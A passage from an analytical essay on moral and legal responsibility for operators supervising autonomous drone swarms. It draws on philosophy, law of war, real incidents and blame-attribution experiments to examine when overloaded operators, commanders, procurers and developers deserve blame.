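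If this is accurate, somebody decided where and when to attack, but nobody judged whether a particular person was a soldier, was wounded or was trying to surrender. The quotation leaves out facts that determine how much control the choice of area gave, such as the size of the field, how recently anyone had looked at it and how long the drones searched.

Ars Technica described the case as a one-time test, so it is poor evidence of routine practice. The ten drones also may not have coordinated with each other, in which case they were not a swarm in the usual sense. The US directive would classify a weapon like this as autonomous and require senior approval for it, but would not forbid it.

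The best physical evidence comes from a Russian attack with a single drone, which killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, its operators had programmed the drone, which resembled a model aeroplane, to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering there. Forensic analysis found that it had no link to a human operator and steered itself with a commercially available chip.

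Nobody could have called that drone back, so reducing the operator's workload with a better display or fewer drones would have made no difference. Only decisions made before launch could have protected those people, including whether to use an experimental system to attack a petrol station in a city.

A Swedish test in September 2026 also relied on choices made in advance. A drone picked its own target and bombed it, but it used a map that a human had drawn (Amir, 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*). Such a map can provide real control if the drone can't attack outside the mapped area and the person who draws it knows what is inside. Both conditions are easier to meet on a test range than in combat.

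### When people rejected the software's targets

The clearest case of human approval preventing a mistake is a Pentagon trial in June 2026, part of a competition for autonomous swarms called Swarm Forge. The drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones in a realistic setting. Some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups that were civilian and outside the designated area, and the commanders rejected the targets. A defence official told Bloomberg that the software had probably reverted to earlier training, in which it had learned to find white Toyota pickups in a desert.

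The official described people in these trials as "on the loop", but added that a human commander confirms the choice of target. If the drones must wait for that confirmation, the commander is in the loop. If the commander had only a veto, the drones could have attacked the trucks unless somebody objected in time.

The trial supports approving each target, at least when the error is fairly obvious and the commanders have time to look. It gives little evidence about a commander who has already approved 200 correct targets that day. The location of the trucks also suggests that the swarm should have had a firm software boundary as well as a commander's approval. The boundary would have blocked an attack outside the designated area even if a tired commander had approved it, and the commander could catch a civilian truck parked inside the area.

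### One operator for a mixed fleet

The Pentagon also wants one person to direct many different kinds of vehicle. On 19 November 2026 it announced progress on its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, the software at the centre of the $100 million competition it launched in January. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) quotes Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who helps to run the Pentagon's unmanned systems programmes, as saying that the work with industry was building capabilities that "cut operator workload", but he gave no figure.

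The software may well reduce the work of giving orders, since one instruction replaces a separate set of controls for each type of vehicle. But it may not reduce the work of checking what the vehicles do, because an operator who launches an aerial drone, a boat and a ground robot with one sentence still has to understand three different machines, each of which can fail in its own way.

Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, said when the competition opened that he wanted the human, as "the ethical decision maker", always to understand clearly what the system is doing and why. In the same statement, quoted by the Defense Innovation Unit, he asked for attacks at greater speed and tempo. Both aims can be met only up to the speed at which one person can still understand what the vehicles are doing. The Pentagon could find that limit by having operators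 supervise the fleet at increasing speeds, with some wrong targets mixed in, and recording when the operators begin to fail to notice them.

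## When is it fair to hold the operator accountable?

It is fair to blame an operator who could have prevented the harm, knew enough to see that they should, and has no good excuse for failing to do so. It can also be fair to blame an operator who lost that control or knowledge through their own fault. If superiors gave the operator more work than anyone could handle, most of the blame belongs with whoever set the workload. The operator may still owe an explanation, because accountability includes explaining an outcome as well as bearing blame for it. These two duties can fall on different people.

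### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The person must have had enough control over the action and known enough about it. In the entry's example, John presses what he thinks is a light switch and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. He controls his finger but doesn't know he is about to hurt her.

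A short decision window can remove either condition, control or knowledge. An operator who has five seconds to stop a strike but needs six to send the command has no control over it. If there is time to press the button but not to look at the target, the operator has control without knowledge. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 were close to this second case. Overload usually removes knowledge first, but it can also remove control, as when a request expires before the operator opens it.

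A poor display can mislead even an operator who has time. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the control room at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had no direct reading of the cooling water level during the 1979 accident. The operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident worse. One swarm commander at Fort Campbell had a map that ran half a minute late, and a delay like that could lead to the same kind of mistake.

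Sometimes the operator's task is itself unreasonable. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) argues that a responsibility should be achievable with the person's abilities and the support available, and should not conflict with their other duties. Expecting someone to take instant control of a self-driving car fails that test. So does ordering one operator to spend 45 seconds checking each target when four arrive every minute.

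### When overload is no excuse

Operators can be to blame for their own ignorance. Philosophers call an act that causes such ignorance a "benighting act". For example, a swarm operator might mute the alerts, or volunteer to run forty drones after failing to keep up with twenty in rehearsal. If the operator later fails to notice that a target is wrong, the blame traces back to the earlier choice, which they had time to think about.

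How much blame an operator deserves for accepting too many drones depends on how freely they accepted them. A contractor who takes extra drones to earn a bonus chooses the load more freely than a junior soldier under orders. The soldier should still report that the number is unmanageable. If a superior hears the report and orders the soldier to carry on, the superior becomes mainly responsible for the load.

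Philosophers disagree about whether to blame operators who sincerely but wrongly believed they could cope. On the strictest view, people are to blame for their ignorance only if they knew they were doing wrong when they brought it about, so these operators have an excuse. On another view, people can be to blame for overconfidence itself. The second view seems more suitable for a trained job, since competence includes knowing one's limits.

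A load can also contribute to a mistake without being heavy enough to excuse it. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school. She spends hours sorting out a dispute there and forgets the dog, which collapses. The dispute explains why she forgot, but the example assumes it wasn't overwhelming enough to excuse her. Some philosophers blame her because she could and should have remembered. Others object that remembering isn't under a person's direct control.

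An inquiry could often settle whether workload excuses an operator's mistake by having several other trained operators work through a recording of the same events, which safety investigators call a substitution test. Blaming the original operator is hard to justify if most of the others also fail to notice that the target is wrong, but workload is a weak excuse if nearly all of them notice. The test works only if they face the full stream of requests and don't know that a mistake is coming.

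### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe a person who is blamed for a failure they had little control over. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation.

Her main aviation case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft lost some of its automatic protections. One pilot pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. As the nose rose further, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

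The French investigation found a combination of causes, including how the aircraft gave feedback and how the crew was trained, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that this type of sensor could ice up and had begun to replace it, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish connects the focus on the pilots with a US aviation rule that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. The rule sensibly settles who has the final say on board, but it doesn't mean the pilot deserves all the blame when something goes wrong.

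The pilots were partly to blame, and by Elish's own account they had enough information to recover. A person in a moral crumple zone can therefore have made a serious mistake and still be treated unfairly, by being given too much of the blame.

The driver of the Uber test car that hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 was in a position closer to a swarm operator's, because the driver's job was to watch and intervene. According to Devitt (2022), Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one the year before, so the driver had nobody to share the watching with. The car's software repeatedly misclassified Herzberg and sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before the impact. The driver had been looking at a phone and would probably have seen her otherwise.

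No trial found the driver solely liable, although Devitt writes that a judge did. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber in 2019, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Some blame for the driver seems fair, but Uber had created a job in which inattention was predictable and then removed the second person who might have prevented it.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed technicians that it had delivered no dose. Elish notes that the public learned of the accidents almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects operators to become "crumple zones", blamed for failures they had little control over, mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. She studied too few cases to show how common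 this is, but a mistaken drone strike with a named person at the console would be that kind of accident.

### When nobody is to blame

An older worry is that there may be nobody to blame at all. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine only as far as they can control it. Nobody would blame a technician on Earth for losing a Mars rover in a hole while steering it through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the rover instead steers itself using what it has learned on Mars, the technician didn't choose the route, and the programmer couldn't have predicted what the rover would learn. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap because nobody has enough control to take responsibility for what the machine does.

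*The Start Button Problem* (2025) offers a way to close the accountability gap. It argues that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon is open to blame because they chose to do so and could foresee that it might make mistakes. This establishes that the commander took a risk, but not that the risk was unreasonable, since a commander who fires artillery also knows that some shells will miss. The argument is stronger if the commander knew how often the weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. It applies to whoever launched the swarm, who may not be the operator.

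Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that such gaps don't require a learning machine, because large organisations already spread decisions over so many people that each may have an excuse. They divide the problem into four gaps, which could arise with a swarm as follows:

| Gap | What is missing | Example with a swarm |
|---|---|---|
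| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | A strike kills civilians, and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their decisions to each other | The operator can't tell the commander why the swarm chose that lorry |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain themselves to the public | The ministry can't answer the victims' families because a contractor keeps the software secret |
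| Active responsibility | People who recognise and fulfil their duty to prevent harm | The developers assume that protecting civilians is the operator's job |

Only the culpability gap is about blame, so an inquiry that rightly clears the operator may still leave the other three gaps open. The active responsibility gap opens before any harm occurs, so it is the most useful one for designers to look for.

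Some culpability gaps may be acceptable. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that no one is to blame for a bridge collapse if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree in principle, but reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge and are still working it out for AI.

Matthias fears that nobody will be responsible, while Elish fears that the wrong person will be held responsible. The first problem can lead to the second, because people who can't find anyone to blame may scapegoat the operator, who is easy to identify. The remedies can also conflict. Declaring in advance that the operator is responsible for every strike formally closes the responsibility gap but makes the operator a moral crumple zone. Excusing the operator avoids this but leaves the gap open unless somebody else is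 held responsible.

### Bad, mad and "cooked" operators

Devitt applies these ideas to civilian deaths caused by military teams of humans and AI. Armed forces tend to attribute such deaths to "bad apples", who kill civilians deliberately, or "mad apples", who have lost the ability to make sound decisions. Devitt adds "cooked apples", good soldiers whom the organisation has put in an untenable position. For example, they may receive a confident recommendation that they can't check and then take the blame when it is wrong.

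Devitt draws on Neta Crawford, who divides unintended civilian deaths into genuine accidents, deaths that an organisation's rules and procedures systematically produce, and deaths that commanders foresee and accept as proportionate. Crawford argues that armed forces often describe systematic deaths as accidents. If one operator has to supervise so many drones that some attacks always go unchecked, the resulting deaths are systematic, even if each looks like one person's lapse.

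Devitt's military example is the 2015 US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. The aircraft was crewed, so the attack did not involve drone autonomy. The punishments included reprimands, retraining and removal from command. Devitt says nobody at a higher level took responsibility for the systems behind the attack. That is a fair complaint about the systems, although a general was among those punished.

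Devitt proposes finding such positions in advance by asking operators in trials at which decision points they felt free, capable and responsible. The answers would help locate weak points, but they measure what people feel, and an operator may feel in control of a decision while relying on a wrong label.

Longo uses a similar distinction from the philosopher Maureen Sie between "mad", "bad" and "disagreeing", and applies "mad" to overload as well as other failures of competence. Suppose an operator lets a drone attack a fuel lorry driven by a civilian. If the operator never had time to open the request to attack, they were overloaded ("mad"). If they ignored it to watch a film, they committed a culpable violation ("bad"). If they studied it and concluded that the rules allowed the attack, they may have reasonably disagreed with the reviewers about what the rules mean ("disagreeing").

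Overload calls for fewer drones or more people, a culpable violation calls for discipline, and a reasonable disagreement calls for clearer rules. Punishing all three operators would leave the overload and the unclear rules in place. To tell the cases apart, Longo wants the records to show the reasons available to the operator at the time as well as the outcome.

### What the law requires

An operator's criminal liability usually depends on what they intended and knew. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians is a war crime only if the attacker intended to attack them, and launching a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the attacker knew it would cause clearly excessive civilian harm. An operator who believed that a bus was a troop carrier, or never saw the request, has committed neither crime. After Kunduz, the US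 military concluded that the strike was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

Some courts accept a lower standard. In the 2003 Galić case, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness, but not negligence, could be enough to convict someone of attacking civilians. An operator who realised that the software often mistook buses for troop carriers, and let the attacks continue anyway, would be at greater risk of conviction under that standard. National military law can go further. US service members, for example, can be charged with negligent dereliction of duty. A failure to veto an attack is harder to prosecute, because criminal law generally punishes a failure to act only if the person had a legal duty to act.

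Under the Rome Statute's rules on **command responsibility**, military commanders are liable if they knew or should have known that forces under their effective control were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or report them. "Should have known" is easier to prove than intention, but somebody under the commander must have committed a crime. A drone can't commit one, and if the operator made an honest mistake, there may be no crime to hold the commander responsible for.

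Devitt cites Miller's proposal to define meaningful human control as the control commanders need to meet their duty to prevent violations. Commanders would have to limit where and when a weapon operates, and might have to add supervision where many civilians are present. This would make staffing part of a commander's legal duty, although a court could still convict a commander under command responsibility only if there was an underlying crime.

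State responsibility doesn't require proof that any individual had a guilty mind. If armed forces violate the law of war, their state is responsible and owes reparation. But a reasonable mistake about a target may not count as a violation, and few victims have a court where they can bring a claim.

The Lieber Institute article of July 2026 argues that the law already applies to swarms and that the difficulty is finding the human decision it depends on. The article relates this to its three ways of organising a swarm, all of which it sees in the war in Ukraine:

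- If every drone must meet its own targeting threshold, as in some small Ukrainian teams, responsibility should be fairly easy to trace. This seems right only if a person confirms each attack, because a threshold that software applies by itself is not a human decision.
- If the operation succeeds when enough drones get through, responsibility spreads across the whole group, and no single drone's record shows whether the attack was lawful.
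- If one drone leads and the others follow, as analysts have described in Russian long-range strikes, an investigator can ask whether the person who set the leader's parameters understood what the followers would do. An error in the leader spreads to all of them.

The article's claim that designers fix the place of the human decision before the swarm flies is too strong for systems such as Auterion's, where the human check is a policy that a commander could change. But the article's recommendation still makes sense. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review new weapons for legality, and reviewers should be able to say where a human judges the attack in each mode of operation.

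The article also recommends tamper-evident records of what the sensors detected, how confident the software was and when each step occurred. It warns that an enemy could feed a swarm false information for weeks and the records would still look consistent. To judge an operator fairly, an inquiry would also need to know what was on their screen and how many other requests were waiting.

### A missed veto

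In the earlier example, one operator receives four attack requests a minute from forty drones and needs 45 seconds to check each. Suppose each drone attacks unless the operator objects within a minute. The software labels a bus as a troop carrier while the operator is checking another vehicle. The operator doesn't open the request within the minute, so the drone attacks the bus.

An investigator watching the recording will see that the operator could have saved the passengers by opening the bus request. The operator could also have opened any of the other requests, but could not have prevented every wrong attack, because the operator can properly check only a third of the requests. If 12 of an hour's 240 targets are wrong, about eight of those will go unchecked even if the operator never rests.

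It is fairer to judge the operator on whether they chose sensibly which requests to open. They deserve criticism if the screen showed the "troop carrier" parked beside a market and they checked a tank in an empty field instead. If all the requests looked alike, leaving this one unchecked was bad luck.

The judgement also changes if the operator could have held all attacks with one command. Although they didn't know about the bus, they knew they weren't keeping up, so letting the attacks continue would be hard to excuse unless the commander had forbidden such holds or punished people for using them.

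The operator is only one of the people who could have prevented the attack:

| Person | What they knew or could have found out | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Requests were expiring unchecked | Which requests to open, and whether to hold the attacks if the system allowed it |
| Commander | How many requests were arriving and how many people were checking them | The number of drones or reviewers, the search area, or the rule that silence meant consent |
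| Procurer | Whether anyone had tested one operator with forty drones and some wrong targets | The contract, the acceptance tests and the recommended staffing |
| Developer | How often the software confused buses with troop carriers | The software, the display and the warnings to the buyer |

In this version, the commander seems the most blameworthy. The commander could easily have calculated that two-thirds of the attacks would go unchecked, and had several ways to prevent it. The commander might answer that the procurer had approved one operator for forty drones. The procurer might have relied on the developer's tests, and the developer might have assumed that the army would use more operators.

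Each excuse could be honest, but these people's ignorance is harder to excuse than the operator's, because they had months to ask questions and the operator had a minute. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of organisations that failed to act on what some of their people knew. Before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, people in several teams at NASA and its contractors knew that a seal might fail, but the organisation didn't put that knowledge together. Boeing didn't tell pilots about important differences in a new subsystem on the 737 MAX, which led to fatal crashes. If the drone developer had similarly not disclosed how often the software misidentified buses, much of the blame would shift to the developer.

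An operator supervising four drones instead of forty could deserve most of the blame. Proper checks would take up only about 30% of their time, so if they failed to notice the bus because they were watching a film, the commander's staffing would not excuse them.

### Would excusing operators make them careless?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that the more people can legitimately avoid blame, the less reason they have to be careful, attentive and skilled. An operator who knows that saying "I was overloaded" will end an inquiry may stop trying to keep up.

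This is a good reason to examine the excuse carefully, but not to reject it. The threat of punishment may make an inattentive operator pay attention, but it can't give a fully occupied one another 30 seconds. Operators who could have done better can't use the excuse, so they still have an incentive to take care. The same argument applies to commanders and procurers, who will have less reason to provide enough staff if the operator always takes the blame.

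Punishing honest mistakes may also make operators hide near misses, which would deprive the organisation of warnings. Kroll and colleagues recommend generally assuming that people who run a system are acting in good faith and judging as well as they can with the information they have. An inquiry can start from that assumption and drop it if the evidence shows that the operator was careless.

One can also demand an explanation without assigning blame. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) defends "strict moral answerability" for people who set the rules for an AI agent before it acts. It argues that they must answer for what the agent does, even if they were not at fault, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. With a swarm, this duty would fall mainly on the commander, but the operator could still owe an honest account of what they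 saw and did.

This keeps pressure on everyone to take care, but it may be hard to maintain. Operators won't speak freely if their explanations can be used to discipline them, so the organisation would have to keep most safety reviews separate from punishment.

### Moral injury

Operators may blame themselves even if an inquiry clears them. Moral injury is the psychological harm people suffer when they feel their work has compromised their ethics. Devitt describes two ways working with AI could cause it. An operator may become an "extreme moral witness", who watches a target closely enough to feel connected to the person and then takes part in killing them. Or an operator may be in a moral crumple zone and feel guilty for a failure of the whole system.

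Physical distance doesn't reliably protect operators from distress. Longo points out that detailed sensor images can make them feel closer to the people they watch while leaving them unable to help. They may feel remorse even if they broke no rule and nobody holds them responsible. Jammed sensors or contradictory information can also leave them feeling powerless when they most need to act.

Devitt cites a 2019 air force study that found post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in 6.15% of pilots of remotely piloted aircraft, and stresses that most such pilots suffer neither PTSD nor moral injury. The figure is a poor guide to swarm operators, who do a different job, and it does not measure moral injury, which is distinct from PTSD.

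Operators can also feel too little responsibility, which Devitt calls moral disengagement. In a drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, the people who felt less responsible didn't assign more responsibility to the AI or its developer.

Devitt suggests using software to limit how many disturbing images each operator sees, or to share them among a team. Before an attack, this could remove the details an operator needs to tell a bus from a troop carrier. It seems safer after an attack, when software could assess much of the damage without making the operator watch. Operators who blame themselves for a missed veto may also benefit from an inquiry that establishes who decided how many drones they had to supervise.

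## How do people judge blame and fairness after a failure?

After a failure, observers tend to blame the supervisor, often even when they accept that the supervisor had little chance of preventing it. Operators feel responsible mainly when they seem to have had a choice, whether or not any of their options would have helped. Most of the evidence comes from short experiments about cars, hospitals and single drones, and none directly tests how people judge an overloaded swarm operator.

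### Responsibility, blame and fairness

Blame is criticism of a person for what they did or failed to do. Fairness concerns how others treat that person, given what the person could have done. Suppose a drone attacks a bus while its operator is checking another target. An observer could think the operator was responsible for watching the drones but only slightly to blame for missing this one, and that a formal reprimand would be unfair.

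*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) distinguishes two senses of "responsibility". Role responsibility means the duties that come with a job, and causal responsibility means the person's actual influence on the outcome. An operator may have the authority to override every decision and still have little influence on the outcome.

Experiments often mix these meanings. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked how far each party was "responsible for the accident" and deliberately let participants interpret the word. Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, averaged participants' answers about whether someone had caused an accident, was morally responsible for it and was blameworthy. The questionnaire by Faas and colleagues has separate items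 for responsibility, causation, blame and deserved punishment. High scores in different studies may therefore mean different things. Researchers also rarely ask participants whether blaming the operator would be fair. They usually measure how much participants blame the operator, then argue about fairness themselves.

### What operators feel about themselves

In the delivery-drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people who had only one available action felt less responsible for the final crash than those who had a choice. They also felt that they had contributed less to causing it and knew less about why it happened.

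Participants with two or more actions could not know that the crash was unavoidable, so their sense of responsibility depended on the choice they appeared to have. Two actions were enough to produce this effect, since people with two, four and six did not differ significantly. A designer could exploit this by adding a second button that does nothing useful, to make operators feel responsible without giving them control. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices.

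A swarm operator who can only approve or reject a proposed attack is in much the same position as the participants who were offered only one action and could accept or reject it. But rejecting an attack can save lives, whereas rejecting the action never saved the delivery drone. Operators might therefore feel more responsible for approving a strike than those participants felt for the crash.

It is less clear whether people with one action shifted responsibility to the software. According to the paper's abstract, ratings of the AI did not change between conditions, but the results section reports a significant difference between people with one action and people with six.

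Being asked to make a decision can also make people feel more responsible. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Andersson and Othman (2026) showed 33 people video simulations of a ground vehicle carrying supplies, with a drone scouting about ten seconds ahead. In one mission, the vehicle made every decision and the participant could not intervene. In the other, it stopped at possible obstacles and asked whether the participant wanted to take over or let it continue.

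| | Vehicle decides | Vehicle asks the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Felt responsibility (1 to 7) | 2.94 | 3.85 |
| Mental demand (20-point scale) | 6.46 | 6.27 |

The difference in responsibility was highly significant, while the difference in mental demand could easily have arisen by chance. This is encouraging for designers who want operators to stay involved, but the task was very light. Requests came one at a time, and each scenario ended as soon as the participant pressed a key, so nobody had to drive the vehicle. The scenarios also ended before any harm could occur, so the ratings describe being in charge of a mission rather than being to blame for a failure.

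Responsibility may affect workload more in the field. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) reports on 16 search-and-rescue missions adapted from a DARPA robotics contest. Operators said that their mental load and stress were lower partly because other trained people were also watching the robots for safety. Sharing responsibility seems to have made the job easier, but it can also weaken a person's sense of duty, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, notes that this happens when people share a task with automatic systems as well as with human colleagues.

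### How observers judge a supervisor

Beckers and colleagues came closest to testing whether observers excuse someone who could not have responded in time. Each of their 250 participants read one account of a partly automated car that suddenly asks its driver to take over. The driver fails to take over and the car crashes. In one version, the driver had been paying full attention. In the other four, the driver had been distracted for a short or long time, either by choice, such as looking for a podcast, or because their mind had wandered.

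Participants rated a distracted driver's situation awareness about 31 points lower than an attentive driver's on a 100-point scale, and they judged drivers they saw as less aware to be less able to take over. However, this lower perceived ability had no detectable effect on how responsible they held the driver. They also did not shift responsibility to the car or its manufacturer, whose responsibility ratings were about 65 and 56 points lower than the driver's in the researchers' model.

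Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable and argue that a driver's responsibility should not exceed their ability to control the car. This argument seems too simple for a driver who chose to read the news, since people can be to blame for making themselves unable to respond. It is more convincing for a driver whose mind wandered, because long periods of supervision make that likely. Yet participants held both drivers about equally responsible. Many reasoned that the driver had agreed to supervise the car and should have expected it to fail. The few who mentioned human limits, such as slow reactions, held the driver less responsible, so information about those limits might change some people's minds.

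Observers also seem to care little whether a supervisor had to approve a decision or could only stop it. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract from Utrecht, describes two experiments about an AI system that misclassifies a hospital patient, who then dies. In the first, 260 people read about a nurse who had to authorise the system's decisions, could intervene when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. Responsibility ratings for the nurse were very similar in the first two versions. They changed sharply only when the nurse had no control, by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large effect.

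If people judge swarm operators as they judged the nurse, an operator with a veto who misses one request among 240 in an hour could be blamed about as much as one who approves a wrong target. That could be harsh, because the operator who missed the request may never have opened it, while the one who approved the target at least made a decision about it.

The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. When it did not, participants put more blame on the hospital's IT staff, who had designed the system, and on the board that had commissioned it, but they did not blame the nurse any less. The increases, described in the abstract as pronounced, account for only about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board, after allowing for the experiment's other factors.

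Dawtry and Callan found that people still blamed the humans responsible for safety when they also blamed a robot. In their first experiment, 145 people read short accounts of workplace and other accidents involving either an "autonomous robot" or a "machine". They blamed the robot slightly more than the machine, by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, but blamed the safety manager about equally in both cases. In a later experiment about a military robot involved in a civilian's death, people blamed a more sophisticated robot more than a simpler one, but this did not reduce the blame they gave the humans responsible for its safe operation.

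### When blame moves to someone else

People shift blame when the person's job changes. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports that people judged the supervisor of a supervised AI or robot more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, than the supervisor of a completely autonomous one. They judged the other people and organisations connected with the machine more responsible and more deserving of punishment when it was autonomous. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, found that people redirected blame as drivers and soldiers became less involved in the harm, and also when the driver or soldier did not know about the programming that led to it.

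These experiments suggest that observers respond strongly to a person's official job and much less to whether anyone could do it well. The result about unaware soldiers is a partial exception, because it suggests that people accept ignorance as an excuse when a story states it plainly. An operator's ignorance during an overloaded mission is harder to see, because the information the operator missed was on the screen.

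Across three studies in *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), 628 people judged cases from driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine acted independently. They put more blame on whichever had violated a norm, whether human or machine. In the third study, more blame for one meant less for the other.

The nurse got no such relief, probably because the nurse was supervising the machine. A supervisor who misses a machine's error can seem to have broken a norm too, the duty to catch it. This may also explain why, in an earlier result that Beckers and colleagues cite, people blamed a human driver more than the automation when both failed to avoid a crash. Whether observers judge a swarm operator as even-handedly as Meier and colleagues found may therefore depend on whether they think the job included catching every error.

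### Launching or cancelling a strike

People may also blame an operator for stopping an attack. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz gave 720 people a story in which commanders approve a missile strike on terrorists preparing a suicide bombing. A child then enters the area the missile would hit. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI makes the final decision to launch or cancel.

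| | Called cancelling morally wrong | Called launching morally wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human pilot | 26% | 15% |
| Drone or AI | 20% | 28% |

Blame ratings showed a similar pattern, though the effect was small. People blamed the pilot more than the machines for cancelling, and less for launching. The researchers excluded participants who denied that a machine could be a moral agent, which removed 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone. The figures for machines therefore come only from people who accepted that a machine could be a moral agent.

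In two follow-up studies, participants thought that the human and the machines had the same obligation to launch. Malle and colleagues therefore suspect that people saw the pilot as part of a chain of command, where an approved plan justifies the actions that follow it but departing from the plan needs its own justification. When the pilot in the story checked with the commanders and received full authority to decide, the extra blame for cancelling fell from over 20 points to 8.5 on a 100-point scale, though this change narrowly missed statistical significance.

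If the explanation is right, commanders could make a veto easier to use by telling operators explicitly and publicly that they have the authority to hold an attack. The story is an unusual test, though, because most participants wanted the strike to go ahead. An operator who cancels an attack because the target may be a bus would probably get more sympathy. The pilot also knew about the child and chose deliberately, so the experiment does not show how people judge someone who never noticed the problem.

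In a 2019 comparison of human-operated drones and autonomous weapons, blame depended on who was answering. In the first study, the average blame score was 23 for the actions of human-operated drones, against 15 and 18 for two descriptions of an autonomous weapon. In the second, civilians blamed the autonomous weapon's actions more. Both groups considered the actions of the two kinds of weapon equally fair. People can therefore assign different levels of blame to actions they consider equally fair. The fairness question was about what the weapons did, not whether anyone should punish their operators.

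### The same mistake seen by the operator and by managers

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, compared people's opinions with a calculated measure of responsibility. They studied an Israeli dairy where sensors report when a milk tank is empty and an operator then starts an automatic wash. If a sensor is wrong, the wash ruins the milk. Their measure is:

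causal responsibility = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

Here X is the operator's action, Y is the machine's signal and H is uncertainty as defined in information theory. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the operator's action that remains once one knows the signal. The result is 1 if the operator acts independently of the signal and 0 if the signal completely determines the action.

Only about one alert in 4,000 was false. Washing a tank that still held milk cost 5,040 shekels on average, and climbing up to check an empty one cost 750 shekels in lost production. An operator who suspected a false alert would be right only about 0.2% of the time, so obeying the alert even then would cost about 11 shekels on average, and checking about 748. The best policy was therefore always to obey, which makes the operator's causal responsibility zero.

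Researchers asked five dairy employees, each with a different job, to judge a scenario in which an operator, alone in the control room on a busy morning, obeys a false alert and ruins 2,000 litres of milk. The employee who worked as an operator rated the responsibility of the operator in the scenario as low. The shift supervisor, the quality manager and the chief financial officer held that operator fully responsible, and the production worker largely agreed with them.

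Douer and colleagues see this as a sign that people hold others more responsible than themselves, and say that an earlier laboratory experiment found the same tendency. But *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), which describes that experiment, reports that participants rated another person's responsibility much like their own. The dairy study cannot settle the matter because it had only five respondents, and Douer and colleagues call their answers anecdotal.

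The managers also had a reasonable argument, because the supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier and the operator could have called to ask. The calculation considers only obeying the alert or climbing the ladder, and a call might have been much less trouble than either. A result of zero therefore means that the operator added nothing to the signal under the assumed policy, but the operator could still deserve blame. If calculated from behaviour, the measure would also be zero for a swarm operator who approved every target without looking, even if that operator had plenty of time to check.

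### Firefighting crews

Field evidence on accountability comes mainly from firefighting. In *Accountability in Autonomous Drone-Based Firefighting*, Katsiuba, Boos and colleagues (2025) examined two field trials of autonomous drones and found substantial uncertainty about who was accountable for what. They used a framework by the political scientist Mark Bovens, in which accountability is a relationship where one party has to explain its conduct to another that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences.

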